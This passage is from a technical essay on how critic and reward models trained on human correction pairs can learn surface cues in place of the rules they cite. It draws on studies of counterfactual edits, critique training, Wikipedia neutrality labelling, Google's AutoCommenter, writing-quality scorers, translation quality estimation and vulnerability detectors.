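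Joshi and He analyse this in a linear model with relevant and irrelevant features. If the editors change all the relevant features, the model learns to ignore the irrelevant ones, as Kaushik and colleagues intended. But training on the edits can be worse than training without them if the editors change only some of the relevant features. In their simplified case, this happens when the edited features account for less than about 77% of the relevant signal's total strength, measured by squared size.

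They tested the idea with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on edited SNLI examples. Each edited training set held 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type. A model trained on insertions scored 79.3% on new insertions but 67.8% on examples in which the editor had replaced a word. A model trained on 1,400 unedited examples scored 75.2% on those replacements. The gap was larger on edits that changed a negation, where the insertion model scored 55.0% and the unedited baseline scored 69.3%. On BoolQ, however, a model trained on word replacements beat the unedited baseline on every type of edit they tested.

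Something similar could happen with the refund rule, although no study has tested this. If reviewers nearly always correct the promise by adding "if it qualifies", a critic can learn to accept replies that contain "if" and flag promises that don't. It would then flag "I have checked your order and will refund you today", which obeys the rule.

Editors' habits can also strengthen a misleading correlation already in the data. In SNLI, the word "not" was already correlated with contradiction, and the workers who rewrote SNLI examples for Kaushik and colleagues often created contradictions by adding a negation. Joshi and He tested models on examples that contain a negation word but are not contradictions. Training with the edits lowered accuracy from 57.5% to 49.6% on synthetic examples and from 63.3% to 55.7% on natural ones.

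Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) reported a similarly disappointing result a year earlier, in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained RoBERTa on a combined set of 8,300 original and edited SNLI examples, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples, and on the 1,700 originals alone. On MultiNLI, the model trained on the combined set did better than the one trained on the originals alone, but no better than the one trained on ordinary examples. It did worse than both on sentences to which a program had added "and false is not true", which doesn't change their meaning. One possible cause is that the combined set was less varied. It contained only about 70% as many distinct four-word sequences as the ordinary set, because an edited sentence repeats most of its original.

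These findings limit the case for minimal edits but don't refute it. Kaushik and colleagues found their clearest gains in sentiment, where a few strong words often decide the label. The negative results mostly concern inference, where almost any word can decide it. A handbook probably contains both rules that depend on a few strong words and rules that can depend on almost any word.

### Edited texts are recognisable

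Edits leave traces even when editors try to keep them minimal. In *Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels*, Schmaltz (2019) trained a classifier to distinguish Kaushik and colleagues' original film reviews from the revised ones, regardless of sentiment. It was right on 79.6% of 976 test reviews (84.0% of negative reviews and 75.2% of positive ones). Kaushik and colleagues had earlier got 77.3% on the same check with BERT.

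Revisions by researchers also contain surface cues, so careless crowd workers are not the whole explanation. Schmaltz ran the same classifier on reviews that researchers had revised, the set on which Gardner and colleagues measured an edit sensitivity of 1.00. The classifier had not seen these researchers' work in training, but it separated originals from revisions with 77.8% accuracy. Blunt words such as "terrible" and "awful" pointed to a revision, while "but" and "waste" pointed to an original. Some revised phrases were odd English, such as "Highly, hugely not recommended!", which replaced a recommendation of the film.

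The traces also affect how to interpret the gains from training on edited data. In Schmaltz's tests, a model trained on about 3,400 original reviews labelled the sentiment of 88.7% of revised reviews correctly. Replacing half of the originals with revisions of the other half raised this to 96.5%. When Schmaltz combined the same revisions with unrelated originals, so that no review appeared in both versions, the model still reached 95.7%. In this comparison, most of the gain came from familiarity with the revisers' language rather than from seeing both versions of a review. With a larger training set, the unpaired revisions accounted for only about a third of the gain, so the split depends on the mix of data.

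### From two-way to one-way editing

Recognising a revision doesn't help predict sentiment in the film data, but I expect it to help a lot in correction pairs. I infer this from the evidence above.

1. Editing leaves traces that a model can detect. Schmaltz measured this for film reviews. For corrections of rejected texts it is an assumption, supported by the regular habits of human correctors.
2. In the film data, editors worked in both directions. Of the 488 revised test reviews, 245 are negative and 243 are positive, so a model that knows a review is a revision still has to work out its sentiment.
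3. Corrections run in one direction, so the edited text is always the one labelled "not violated". Drafts that passed review unchanged would loosen this tie, but a collection of correction pairs contains none.
4. A critic that learns to detect editing has therefore learned to predict the label. If it detected corrections as well as Schmaltz's classifier detected revisions, it would label about 80% of the texts correctly, well above the 62.5% available from spelling.
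5. In use, such a critic would tend to flag any text that nobody has edited, including compliant first drafts.

The 80% in step 4 is the least certain number here. Reversing a film review forces an editor to insert strong and sometimes awkward words, and correcting a customer service reply doesn't. But the film editors also had instructions to avoid unnecessary changes, and most correctors have none. The traces in real correction pairs could therefore be fainter or much clearer than those in the film reviews.

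### Why learners take the easy feature

The surface features and the repair both predict the label, and the repair predicts it better. Training can still favour the surface features if a model can detect them more accurately. *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a small linear model. One feature determines the label, and a second feature is irrelevant but correlated with the first because they have a common cause. In a correction pair, the common cause would be the reviewer, who repairs the promise and fixes the spelling.

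If the learner measures the relevant feature exactly, the irrelevant one gets a weight of zero. If the measurement is noisy, part of the weight moves to the irrelevant feature. With every constant and variance in the model set to 1 and noise of variance $v$ added to the relevant feature, the best-fitting weights are

$$\text{relevant} = \frac{3}{3+2v}, \qquad \text{irrelevant} = \frac{v}{3+2v}$$

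Without noise, the weights on the rule and the surface feature are 1 and 0. At a noise level of $v = 3$, both are one third, and as the noise grows without limit, they approach 0 and one half. A critic can detect capital letters almost perfectly, but it may be less reliable at detecting whether a promise depends on a check, especially early in training. Kaushik and colleagues argue that imperfectly learned features act like noisy measurements, though they call their analysis speculative.

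Neural networks can ignore a harder feature altogether when a simpler one also predicts the label. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as simpler if a classifier needs fewer straight segments in its decision boundary to use it fully. The researchers built datasets in which a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. After training, they shuffled the simple feature among the test examples to break its link with the label, and performance fell to chance. When they shuffled all the complex features instead, performance did not change.

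Shah and colleagues found the same with images that stacked a handwritten digit on a photograph of a car or truck, where the networks used only the digit. In one of their synthetic datasets, the networks still relied on the simple feature even though it alone allowed at most 95% accuracy and the complex features allowed 100%. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such demonstrations use partly artificial data, where features are easy to define. They give a general definition and rigorously establish the bias for networks with a single hidden layer.

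The Bradley–Terry formula suggests how an easy feature could keep a critic from learning a hard one. During training, each pair pushes the two scores apart with a force of $1-P$, where $P$ is the probability that the scorer already gives to the correct ranking. At the start, $P$ and the force are both 0.5. Once spelling alone separates the scores by 2.6 points, $P$ is 0.93 and the force falls to 0.07. The 270 pairs in which the misspelling disappeared then have only about a seventh of their original influence on what the scorer learns about refunds.

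A critic cannot rely on spelling alone across the whole collection, because most pairs contain no misspelling, but it might rely on several surface features together. Misspellings change in 29% of pairs. If these changes and the changes to capital letters, greetings and exclamation marks in the invented audit table all occurred independently, only 12% of pairs would show none of them. Careless drafts tend to have several faults at once, so the real share would probably be larger, and the critic would learn the rule mostly from those pairs.

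How hard a rule is for a model to detect depends on what the model has already learned. The results for BERT are mixed. On film reviews, BERT scored only 5 points lower on revised tests than on original ones, while the word-count model scored 29 points lower. On inference, after training on 500,000 SNLI pairs, BERT scored 90.4% on ordinary test pairs but 54.3% on pairs in which a worker had rewritten the premise to change the answer. Companies now build critics from much larger models, which may recognise a refund promise before training on corrections begins. Such a model could learn the rule nearly as easily as the spelling, and the argument from simplicity would then be much weaker. The argument from one-way editing would still hold, because the traces the reviewer left would predict the label just as well.

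## Why a cited rule does not show that the rule was applied

A critic can write a flag that quotes a passage, names a rule and explains the breach without applying the rule. It learns to write each of these parts from examples, and it can do so by picking up patterns that have little to do with what the rule requires.

### How a critic learns to write a flag

In *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) number the sentences of an answer and have the critic flag each flaw. Each flag gives the sentence number, a description of the flaw, the criterion it falls under, a severity from "negligible" to "severe", and a suggested revision. Four language models wrote such critiques of about 32,000 answers. GPT-4 then judged every flag, dropped or repaired the bad ones, and merged the rest into one critique per answer. The researchers trained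 a smaller model to reproduce the merged critiques. Since no human corrections were involved, this work is evidence about how to train such a critic, but not about the effect of incidental edits.

A language model writes one piece of text at a time, each depending on what came before. If a critic reads a text $x$ and writes a quotation $q$, a rule $k$ and an explanation $e$ in that order, the probability of the whole flag is

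$$P(q, k, e \mid x) = P(q \mid x)\; P(k \mid x, q)\; P(e \mid x, q, k)$$

Training on examples raises this product for the flags in the training set. The formula does not require the critic to compare the passage with the rule, so the critic can learn a shortcut for each of the three factors.

- **The passage.** Since a correction pair doesn't mark the words that broke the rule, a developer might take the quotation from the words the reviewer changed. In the refund pair, this would turn "hi" and "!!" into examples of broken refund rules, alongside the promise itself.
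- **The rule.** If every training example concerns the refund rule, $P(k \mid x, q)$ can reach 1 for any passage. With a whole handbook, the critic could still guess the rule from the topic, for example by citing the refund rule whenever a passage mentions money.
- **The explanation.** By this point the critic has already written the passage and the rule, so it only has to connect them. A fluent model can usually do that whether or not the passage breaks the rule.

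### The exclamation marks and the refund rule

Suppose a support agent writes, "Hello, I am sorry about the delay!! I will check your order, and if it qualifies we will refund you." This reply obeys the refund rule, but a critic trained on correction pairs might still flag it.

| Part of the flag | What the critic writes | How a shortcut could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | "!!" | Reviewers usually deleted exclamation marks, so most texts with "!!" were rejected ones |
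| Rule | "Do not promise a refund before the order has been checked" | Every flag in training cited this rule |
| Explanation | "The exclamation marks make the refund sound certain before anyone has checked the order." | Explanations in training linked the quoted words to the cited rule |

Most readers would notice that something is wrong with this flag. If nearly all the quotations in the critic's training data contained the word "refund", the critic might react to the "!!" but quote "we will refund you", and the error would be harder to notice. On the compliant reply, that flag would be wrong but plausible. On the original rejected draft, the same shortcut would produce a flag with the right passage, the right rule and a sensible explanation, so someone who checked the critic only on rejected drafts would not detect the shortcut.

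### Ways a flag can fail

GPT-4 judged the flags in Lan and colleagues' data and sorted them into seven categories. Human annotators assigned each category a penalty, and the penalties for all the flags in a critique add up to a measure of how bad the critique is. The examples from the refund case are invented.

| Category | Penalty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and helpful | 0 | Quotes "we will refund you" in the rejected draft and suggests adding a condition |
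| Sound passage criticised | 5 | Cites the refund rule against "if it qualifies we will refund you" |
| Unreasonable description | 4 | Quotes the outright promise but says the fault is that it is too vague |
| Unreasonable suggestion | 4 | Suggests the revision "We will definitely refund you today." |
| Wrong criterion | 2 | Files the lower-case "hi" under the refund rule instead of a rule on greetings |
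| Wrong severity | 1 | Calls the outright promise negligible |
| Unhelpful suggestion | 1 | Suggests a harmless rewording that doesn't improve the reply |

These penalties make sense for general feedback, where a writer can use a comment even if it appears under the wrong heading, but they fit a rule-citing critic less well. If a company blocks every reply that breaks the refund rule, filing a greeting under that rule blocks a reply that should have gone out. The penalty for the "!!" flag also depends on the rest of the handbook, even though the critic's mistake is the same. The penalty is 2 for a wrong criterion if another rule bans exclamation marks, and 5 for criticising a sound passage if no rule does.

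None of the categories covers a flag that is right for the wrong reason. Lan and colleagues did test critiques by having four small models use them to revise each answer. They kept a pair of critiques for further training only if the one rated better also led to better revisions. Without this filter, GPT-4's rating of the trained critic's comments fell from 6.07 to 4.84 out of 10. For most tasks, however, a reward model scored the revisions. If that model scores tidy text higher, a critique that only leads to the removal of exclamation marks could pass the filter.

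### Wikipedia's neutrality policy as a test

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested whether language models could apply a written rule to real cases. Three models labelled 300 edits from Pryzant and colleagues' Wikipedia corpus as neutral or biased. Half the edits violated the neutrality policy, and half were neutral rewrites by editors. Each prompt included no policy text, the policy's five main points, or a version focused on word choice, with either ten labelled examples or none. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, were not trained specifically on these pairs, so the results show how prompted models handle a rule, not what models learn from correction pairs.

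Average accuracy was 58%, where guessing would give 50%. The table shows the accuracy without examples.

| Model | No policy text | Main points of the policy | Policy on word choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 57% | 53% | 53% |
| Mistral-Medium | 57% | 60% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | 59% | 63% | 61% |

GPT-4's 63% was the best result in the main experiment. A more elaborate prompt, with 20 examples and worked-out reasoning, reached 64%, which is statistically indistinguishable from 63%. Supplying the policy text made no significant difference for any of the models, but each figure has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit. Even the prompt without the policy text named the policy by its abbreviation, and the models had probably read about it in training. A company's private refund rule would be different, because a model can't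 know it in advance.

Models can quote an edit's actual words and appeal to a real policy, yet still flag the edit wrongly. One edit reported that an advertisement had called Obama a "hypocrite". GPT-4 quoted the word and labelled the edit biased for stating an opinion as a fact, but the edit attributed the opinion to the advertisement. Mistral-Medium made the same mistake with a sentence saying that Iran's rulers had denounced the necktie as a "decadent symbol of western oppression". ChatGPT 3.5 flagged "zionist" as a seriously contested assertion in a description of Lehi, which was a Zionist paramilitary group.

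The models seem to have relied heavily on strongly worded phrases. The biased edits they most often caught contained words such as "brilliant" and "unspoiled", while those they most often missed generally had no such word. The policy does ask editors to avoid judgemental language, so this behavior is better described as applying half of the rule than as a pure surface shortcut. The models responded to opinionated words but often did not account for whose opinion the sentence was reporting.

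The models also differed in how readily they called an edit biased. Without examples, ChatGPT 3.5 called 83% of the edits biased, whereas Mistral-Medium erred towards calling them neutral. These tendencies persisted across prompts, so the verdict depended more on the model than on the policy text. Some of the low accuracy may come from the labels, because each reflects the judgement of a single editor. The task is also hard for people, and in an earlier study that Ashkinaze and colleagues cite, crowd workers identified the biased word in an edit only 37% of the time.

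GPT-4 did better at removing bias when it already knew that an edit broke the policy. Across 200 edits, it removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia editors had removed. But the editors had removed only 37% of the words it removed, and many of its changes concerned grammar or style. Even when it was told to change as few words as possible, this precision reached only 47%. When it also had to write a critique explaining the violation before revising, it removed 82% of the words the editors had removed, up from 67%, but precision fell to 36%. In one case it replaced "noted", describing a photographer, with "widely recognized for his contributions to photography", which is no more neutral.

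Readers nevertheless preferred the models' rewrites. The 147 crowd workers who compared them with the editors' versions judged GPT-4's version more neutral about 70% of the time. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that the grammatical and stylistic changes influenced these judgements. If so, people's approval of a critic's output can be a poor measure of how well the critic applies a rule.

### Google's AutoCommenter

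*AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024) describes AutoCommenter, a critic that Google released to all its developers in October 2023. About 800,000 of its training examples came from human code review comments that linked to a page of coding guidelines. The system is now dated, since it used a 2022 model that could read only about 200 lines of code at a time. It learned from comments and not from corrected versions of the code, so incidental edits can't explain its mistakes.

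AutoCommenter's model reads a file of code and returns a position and a link to a guideline, or nothing if it finds no violation. Its input does not include the guideline. The system, not the model, supplies the explanation by attaching a ready-made summary of the linked page, so in the formula above the explanation depends only on $k$. Developers therefore see the same explanation whatever led the model to choose the link.

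The model misapplied at least one guideline, which tells C++ programmers to use the function `push_back` instead of `emplace_back` where both would do the same job. It learned to make this comment, but also made it where `emplace_back` was the right choice, and where an unrelated type of object merely had a function called `push_back`. This is direct evidence that a critic trained on human comments that cite rules can react to a name instead of the condition in the rule. Names are unusually consistent in code, so the problem may be less clear-cut in prose.

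The model also cited a guideline that no longer supported its comments. Google changed its guideline on Python imports in early 2022, but the training data included older comments based on the previous version. The model kept making comments based on the old rule while linking to the updated page. Within days of the launch to about 3,000 volunteers, users had filed many complaints. The engineers used filters to suppress the outdated comments because retraining would have taken too long.

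Among the comments that received feedback, the share that developers rated positively levelled off at about 54%. Fifteen developers from other teams then judged around 370 of these comments and found 60% useful. Google suppressed 22 guideline links that had produced unhelpful comments and rewrote the summaries for the frequently cited ones, which raised the positive share to 80%. Neither step changed what the model had learned, so some of the improvement may have come from better explanations of the same predictions.

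Only about 10% of the comments in code review received feedback, so Vijayvergiya and colleagues also checked whether developers fixed the problems. They estimate that about 40% of comments led to a fix, based on an automated comparison of 6,000 pairs of code versions and a manual check of 40. This is good evidence that many comments were useful, but it doesn't show how the model found the problems.

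AutoCommenter cited 330 different guideline links, but 85 of them accounted for 90% of its comments. Those 85 accounted for only 35% of the human comments that contained links. This concentration comes partly from the confidence thresholds and filters that Google applied. The model also tended to be more confident about some guidelines than others, whether or not it was right. But conventional code-checking tools could not detect violations of 33 of the 50 guidelines it cited most, so it did not cite only the easiest rules and must have learned more than a few fixed patterns. This is little evidence of how reliably it applied any particular guideline.

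### What a quotation check can establish

A program can easily check whether the words a critic quotes occur in the source. In *Hybrid AI Patterns*, Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) report a pilot study that used such a check. A prompted critic received the rationale for a change to a set of rules and the decisions that the change would affect. It had to report any decision that contradicted the rationale, and to quote the rationale word for word. The critic reviewed each of 20 changes three times, and half of the changes contained one planted contradiction.

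The critic found the planted contradiction in 29 of 30 reviews and made no remark in 29 of 30 reviews of the clean changes. All 34 of its remarks contained an exact quotation, so the check removed none, not even what the critic wrote in the other clean review, which was presumably a false alarm. The pilot shows that a 2026 critic can compare decisions with a stated reason in simple cases. But Handschuh and colleagues point out that the changes were short and the contradictions plain, and that they have not yet measured harder cases.

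A quotation check catches invented quotations and shows a reader where to look, but it can't establish that the quoted passage breaks the rule or prompted the flag. Both the "!!" in the refund example and "hypocrite" in the Wikipedia example would pass. The check also doesn't help when the alleged fault is an omission, such as a missing apology, because there is nothing to quote. Swapping the rule while keeping the text the same is a better test of whether the critic uses the rule.

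A strict check can also discard correct answers. When Handschuh and colleagues added one to a small model that extracted facts from documents, accuracy fell from 60% to 45%. The model often read a value correctly but couldn't quote the document well enough to support it.

### How far explanations constrain a critic

The best argument for written explanations is that they can influence the verdict if the critic writes them first, since everything a language model writes depends on the text before it. In the main Wikipedia experiment, the prompt asked for the label before the reasoning, so the stated reasons could not have influenced the label. Ashkinaze and colleagues also tried prompts in which GPT-4 reasoned before answering. It scored 64% and 62%, compared with 61% and 63% for the corresponding prompts with neither examples nor prior reasoning. This comparison used only about 90 edits,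 so it could have missed a modest improvement, but it showed no sign of a large one.

Training a critic to write more before its verdict seems to help somewhat. Lan and colleagues trained theirs to write a description of the task, a list of criteria and a model answer before flagging anything. GPT-4 rated the critic's comments 5.71 out of 10 with all three and 5.12 without them. Leaving out only the criteria reduced the rating to 5.46, a smaller drop than leaving out either of the other two. Chakrabarty and colleagues' writing-quality scorers also benefited from training with explanations. But these results measure the quality of the output, which can improve without the critic's explanations becoming a true account of how it reached its verdicts.

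In the Wikipedia study, a simple classifier that saw only the words of an explanation could predict with 80% accuracy whether the model's label was right. Explanations that mentioned strongly subjective words such as "sadly" tended to accompany correct labels. This fits with the models doing well when an edit contained an obvious cue. It doesn't show that the stated reason caused the label, because the cue could have produced both the label and the explanation.

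An explanation constrains a critic more when it makes a checkable claim and training penalises false claims. Shao and colleagues' check on the issues reported in proofs is an example. For the refund rule, a reader can compare the claim "the reply promises a refund without making it depend on a check of the order" with the text. "The exclamation marks make the refund sound certain" is much harder to prove wrong, so a critic can keep writing it without learning what the rule requires.

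## What happened when scorers were trained on human corrections

The closest evidence comes from three fields where researchers trained models on human corrections: scoring creative writing, estimating the quality of machine translations, and detecting security flaws in code. None of the studies below trains a critic on rejected texts, corrected texts and cited rules and then measures how much it relies on style, so applying their results to a critic that cites rules is an inference.

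### Writing-quality scorers

Chakrabarty and colleagues trained their scorers on 1,000 pairs from LAMP, a collection of AI-written paragraphs that professional writers edited. They turned each pair into two kinds of training examples. In the pairwise form, the model reads both paragraphs and picks the better one, and the correct answer is always the edited paragraph. Each pair appears in both orders so that the model can't succeed by always picking the second paragraph. In the scalar form, the model reads one paragraph and predicts its quality on a scale from 1 to 10. LAMP records a score before and after editing (3.3 and 7.0 in one case), so each pair gives two scalar examples. A third training set combines both forms and has 4,000 examples.

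The best scorer was ModernBERT-Large, a fairly small model that reads text but does not generate it, trained on the combined data. It averaged 74.3% on five tests of picking the better of two texts. The table compares it with Pangram, a detector of AI-written text that had no training on writing quality. The researchers counted whichever text Pangram rated as more human as its choice.

| Test | Texts compared | Basis for the "better" label | Best scorer | Pangram |
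|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Published fiction and AI versions of it | Published text always wins | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Art or Artifice | Short stories by AI models and people | Expert rankings | 80.6% | 72.6% |
| LAMP test | AI drafts and edited versions | Expert rankings | 72.6% | 56.5% |
| Style Mimic | Award-winning authors and students imitating them | Author's text always wins | 67.3% | 47.3% |
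| LM Arena | Pairs of AI answers | Votes by the public | 51.0% | 48.4% |

The top row suggests that the scorer partly detects AI phrasing. In Synthetic Mirror, the better text is always the human one, so a detector that does not assess quality can get every pair right. The one-way editing in the training data would also reward detecting AI phrasing. GPT-4o, prompted without examples, picked the published text in only 7.5% of these comparisons. Training on a thousand edited paragraphs was enough to give a small model the opposite preference with almost perfect consistency.

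But the scorer also beats the detector where AI phrasing is a weak clue or absent. It leads by 16 points on LAMP, where both texts in each comparison started as AI writing, and by 20 points on Style Mimic, which contains no AI text. The LAMP writers were also correcting AI phrasing, among other things, so a scorer that penalises it has learned something about their standards. A critic for the refund rule that penalised AI phrasing would not be learning the rule, because a reply can sound machine-written without promising anything.

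Both leads are less informative than they look. The LAMP test includes AI-edited versions, so the 72.6% doesn't only measure how well the scorer recognises human edits. On Style Mimic, GPT-4o also reached 67.3% with five examples in its prompt, and OpenAI's o1 reached 68.7% with none. The scorer's result there shows some skill beyond detecting AI text, but a model can get that skill without training on corrections. ModernBERT trained only on scores did worse on Style Mimic, at 59.3%.

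The LM Arena results don't show which of the two readings is correct. The scorer did barely better than guessing there, but no model exceeded 59.6%, and Chakrabarty and colleagues suspect that the public's votes are noisy.

### Single edits and expert rankings

To see how the scorer responds to smaller changes, the researchers undid all the edits in the LAMP test paragraphs and then reapplied them one at a time. The median score rose by 0.2 with each edit, although the scorer had trained only on paragraphs with no edits or all of them, so it does more than recognise a finished revision. But deleting a cliché both improves a paragraph and makes it sound less like AI, so the result doesn't show which of these the scorer rewards. The researchers did not test edits that change the wording without improving it, and a scorer that rewarded each trace of the editors' style could have produced the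 same steady rise.

A study with nine professional writers tested whether the scores match expert taste. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 wrote 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and product marketing. Versions of the same models, trained on the LAMP edits, then produced 20 revisions of each draft. The researchers discarded revisions that scored lower than the draft. For each draft, three of the writers ranked the draft, a random remaining revision and the highest-scoring revision by overall quality, with no other rule to apply.

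The highest-scoring revision had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random revision and 2.26 for the draft. The scorer agreed with the experts on 66% of all comparisons, and on 72.2% when the two scores were more than one point apart. Individual experts preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time when the gap was at most half a point, but 80% of the time when it was more than three points.

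This is good evidence that the scorer is useful for choosing between AI revisions. It is weaker evidence about what the scorer has learned. AI models wrote all the texts, and the experts presumably dislike AI clichés as much as the LAMP editors did, so the scorer could agree with the experts by detecting a surface feature they dislike.

The researchers later retrained the scorer to compare AI writing with the best human writing. They added 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors, all scored 10, and 80 published paragraphs by creative-writing students, all scored 7.5. When the writing prompts gave little detail, the retrained scorer gave award-winning authors a median of 8.9 and the AI models medians between 4.8 and 6.6. The gap may well reflect real quality, but every fully human paragraph in the training data had a high score because of who wrote it, so a scorer that had only learned to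 recognise human prose would also have produced a gap.

### Training with explanations

Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested whether explanations improve a scorer. Professional writers supplied five sample explanations that quoted the paragraphs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote similar ones for the training pairs. Llama 3.1 averaged 57.6% over the five tests when trained on pairs without explanations. It averaged 70.2% when the explanations were part of its training input, and 67.3% when it had to write an explanation along with its choice.

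More than half of the gain from 57.6% to 70.2% comes from Art or Artifice, a test with only 12 writing prompts, where accuracy rose from 45.1% to 80.5%. On Synthetic Mirror, accuracy rose from 88.1% to 100%, but a scorer can achieve that by detecting AI text alone, so the result isn't evidence against a shortcut. The gain on the LAMP test was just 3 points.

On Style Mimic, the explanations raised Llama's accuracy from 35.6% to 43.0%, but it still rated the students' imitations above the originals more than half the time. LAMP's editors had formal training in creative writing, so Llama may have learned to favour the style that such training produces. But the preference may have come from elsewhere, since Skywork, a general-purpose reward model not trained on these edits, scored only 34.0%.

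Explanations therefore help on average, but little of the gain comes from the tests where AI phrasing is least useful. This is some reason to include explanations when training a critic that cites rules, but it isn't evidence that they remove a shortcut.

### Translation and the cost of counting every edit

Translators often correct a machine translation instead of starting from scratch, which is known as post-editing. Researchers use their corrections to train quality estimators, which are scorers that read a source sentence and its translation and predict how good the translation is. A common training label is HTER, roughly the share of words that the corrector changed:

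$$\text{HTER} = \frac{\text{fewest edits that turn the machine translation into the corrected one}}{\text{words in the corrected translation}}$$

If a corrector replaces two words in a ten-word sentence, HTER is 0.2. The formula gives an incidental edit the same weight as one that repairs a serious error, so the label doesn't distinguish between them.

*MLQE-PE* (Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues, 2020) includes both post-edits and direct ratings for the same translations, so the amount of editing can be compared with the judged quality. Professional translators rated each translation from 0 to 100 for how well it conveyed the source, and the post-editors did not see the ratings. In one example, the English sentence describes a man in a cage who enjoys rubbing its rusted bars, and the Chinese translation turned the bars into a pub. Raters gave it 33, but HTER was only 0.33 because the error was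 quick to fix. The corrector also replaced the verb for "rubbing", although the English gloss of both versions has the same word there. In the other example, the translation was literal but faithful, and raters gave it 73. The corrector rewrote it to sound more fluent, and HTER was 1.00.

An estimator trained on those two HTER labels would learn that the faithful translation is three times as bad as the one with the pub. Ratings and HTER also disagree beyond these hand-picked examples. If they measured the same thing, their correlation would be close to −1. It was −0.76 for Romanian to English, −0.42 for English to German, −0.21 for English to Chinese and −0.14 for English to Japanese. Incidental edits can't explain all of the mismatch, because raters disagree with one another and most of the German translations were so similar in quality that even good measures would correlate weakly.

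The dataset also has labels for single words. A program gives a BAD tag to every word that the corrector deleted or replaced. A similar method would turn "hi" and "!!" into examples of a broken refund rule, and here researchers have published the labels as training data for a whole field. The tags are a reasonable way to predict editing work in translation, and they mislead only when someone interprets a BAD tag as a translation error.

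Sun, Guzmán and Specia (2020), in *Are we Estimating or Guesstimating Translation Quality?*, found that estimators could do well on the datasets of the time when they saw only the source or only the translation, although neither alone shows whether the translation is faithful. They concluded that estimators may capture how complex the source is and how fluent the translation is, but do not effectively capture whether the translation preserves the meaning. This is the closest result in translation to the one-sentence classifiers for SNLI. It is less damning because difficult source sentences do lead to worse translations, so a model can legitimately predict editing work from the source alone, even though it has not judged the translation.

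Sun and colleagues also criticised the datasets for containing too many good translations, so that a high guess is usually close to the correct score. MLQE-PE covers 11 language pairs, including several for which machine translation was poor at the time, and its average ratings range from 37 for Nepali to English to 83 for English to German. For German and Chinese, Fomicheva and colleagues favoured unusual source sentences to get a wider spread of quality, though the German ratings still clustered near the top. Having ratings as well as post-edits lets developers train on a label that doesn't count incidental edits, but the resulting estimator may still ignore the source or the translation.

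### Estimators and newer translation systems

A later study suggests that scorers can also pick up surface features from ratings. In *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026) analysed about 6,000 English sentences, each with nine French machine translations and one final version by a human post-editor. COMET, a scorer trained on human ratings, compares a translation with a reference version. For every translation system, longer source sentences tended to get lower COMET scores (rank correlations between −0.26 and −0.33). But length had almost no correlation with the share of words that differed from the post-editor's version.

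Marmonier and colleagues suggest that COMET learned to treat length as a sign of low quality, because long sentences offer more chances for an error and so tended to get lower ratings in its training data. They did not test this hypothesis by changing the length of a sentence while keeping the quality of its translation constant. Lower scores for longer sentences might also be justified. A sentence twice as long with the same error rate contains twice as many errors, so a rater might reasonably give it a lower score even though the share of changed words is the same.

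The post-editors saw a score next to each of the nine translations from COMET-Kiwi, a related estimator that works without a reference. COMET-Kiwi ranked DeepSeek-R1's translations fifth on average, yet they were the closest to the final versions, differing by an average of 12%, compared with 26% for the next-best system. Part of that lead arises because any translation an editor starts from will resemble the result. But the editors could see the scores when they chose which translation to start from, and they often passed over the highest-scoring one.

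Estimators were also worse at ranking DeepSeek-R1's translations than those of a weak older system. In one comparison, the rank correlations were 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.53 for the older system. The estimators could be relying on the typical faults of older systems, or good translations could be harder to rank because they differ less. A company that trains a critic on corrections of one model's drafts would face the same question when it replaced the model.

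### Security flaws and their fixes

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. When programmers fix one, they save the change as a commit, and researchers label the old version of the function "vulnerable" and the new one "not vulnerable". The two versions are effectively a correction pair, with a stated reason for the correction. Like other correction pairs, they can include changes that aren't part of the correction. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu et al., 2024) points out that commits which fix a vulnerability often change surrounding code too, and that older datasets labelled every function the commit changed as vulnerable. In four such datasets, only 25% to 60% of the "vulnerable" labels were correct.

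In their own dataset, PrimeVul, a function counts as vulnerable only if it was the only function the commit changed, or if the public description of the vulnerability points to it. In hand checks, the first criterion gave correct labels 86% of the time and the second 92%. PrimeVul contains 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 harmless ones. Ding and colleagues trained five detectors on the older part of the data and tested them on the newest part. They then gave the detectors 564 pairs, each made up of a vulnerable function and its fixed version, with at least 80% of the text in common.

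| Detector | Ordinary accuracy | Both right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 96.7% | 1.1% | 12.9% | 84.8% | 1.2% |
| CodeBERT | 96.9% | 1.8% | 11.4% | 86.2% | 0.7% |
| UniXcoder | 96.9% | 1.6% | 12.1% | 85.1% | 1.2% |
| StarCoder2 | 97.0% | 2.3% | 8.2% | 88.3% | 1.2% |
| CodeGen2.5 | 96.7% | 3.0% | 10.8% | 84.2% | 2.0% |

Neither the 97% accuracy on the ordinary test set nor the 1% to 3% score on pairs is a good measure of how well the detectors tell harmful functions from harmless ones. Harmless functions make up 97.3% of the ordinary test set, so a program that never flagged anything would be more accurate than all five detectors. The detectors also flag few functions, which limits how many pairs they can get right.

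StarCoder2 flagged 10.5% of the vulnerable functions and 9.4% of their fixed versions. When it flagged a vulnerable function, it also flagged the fixed version 78% of the time. CodeT5 did so 92% of the time. The flags depended mostly on features that the two versions share, such as what the function does, and hardly at all on whether the flaw was still there.

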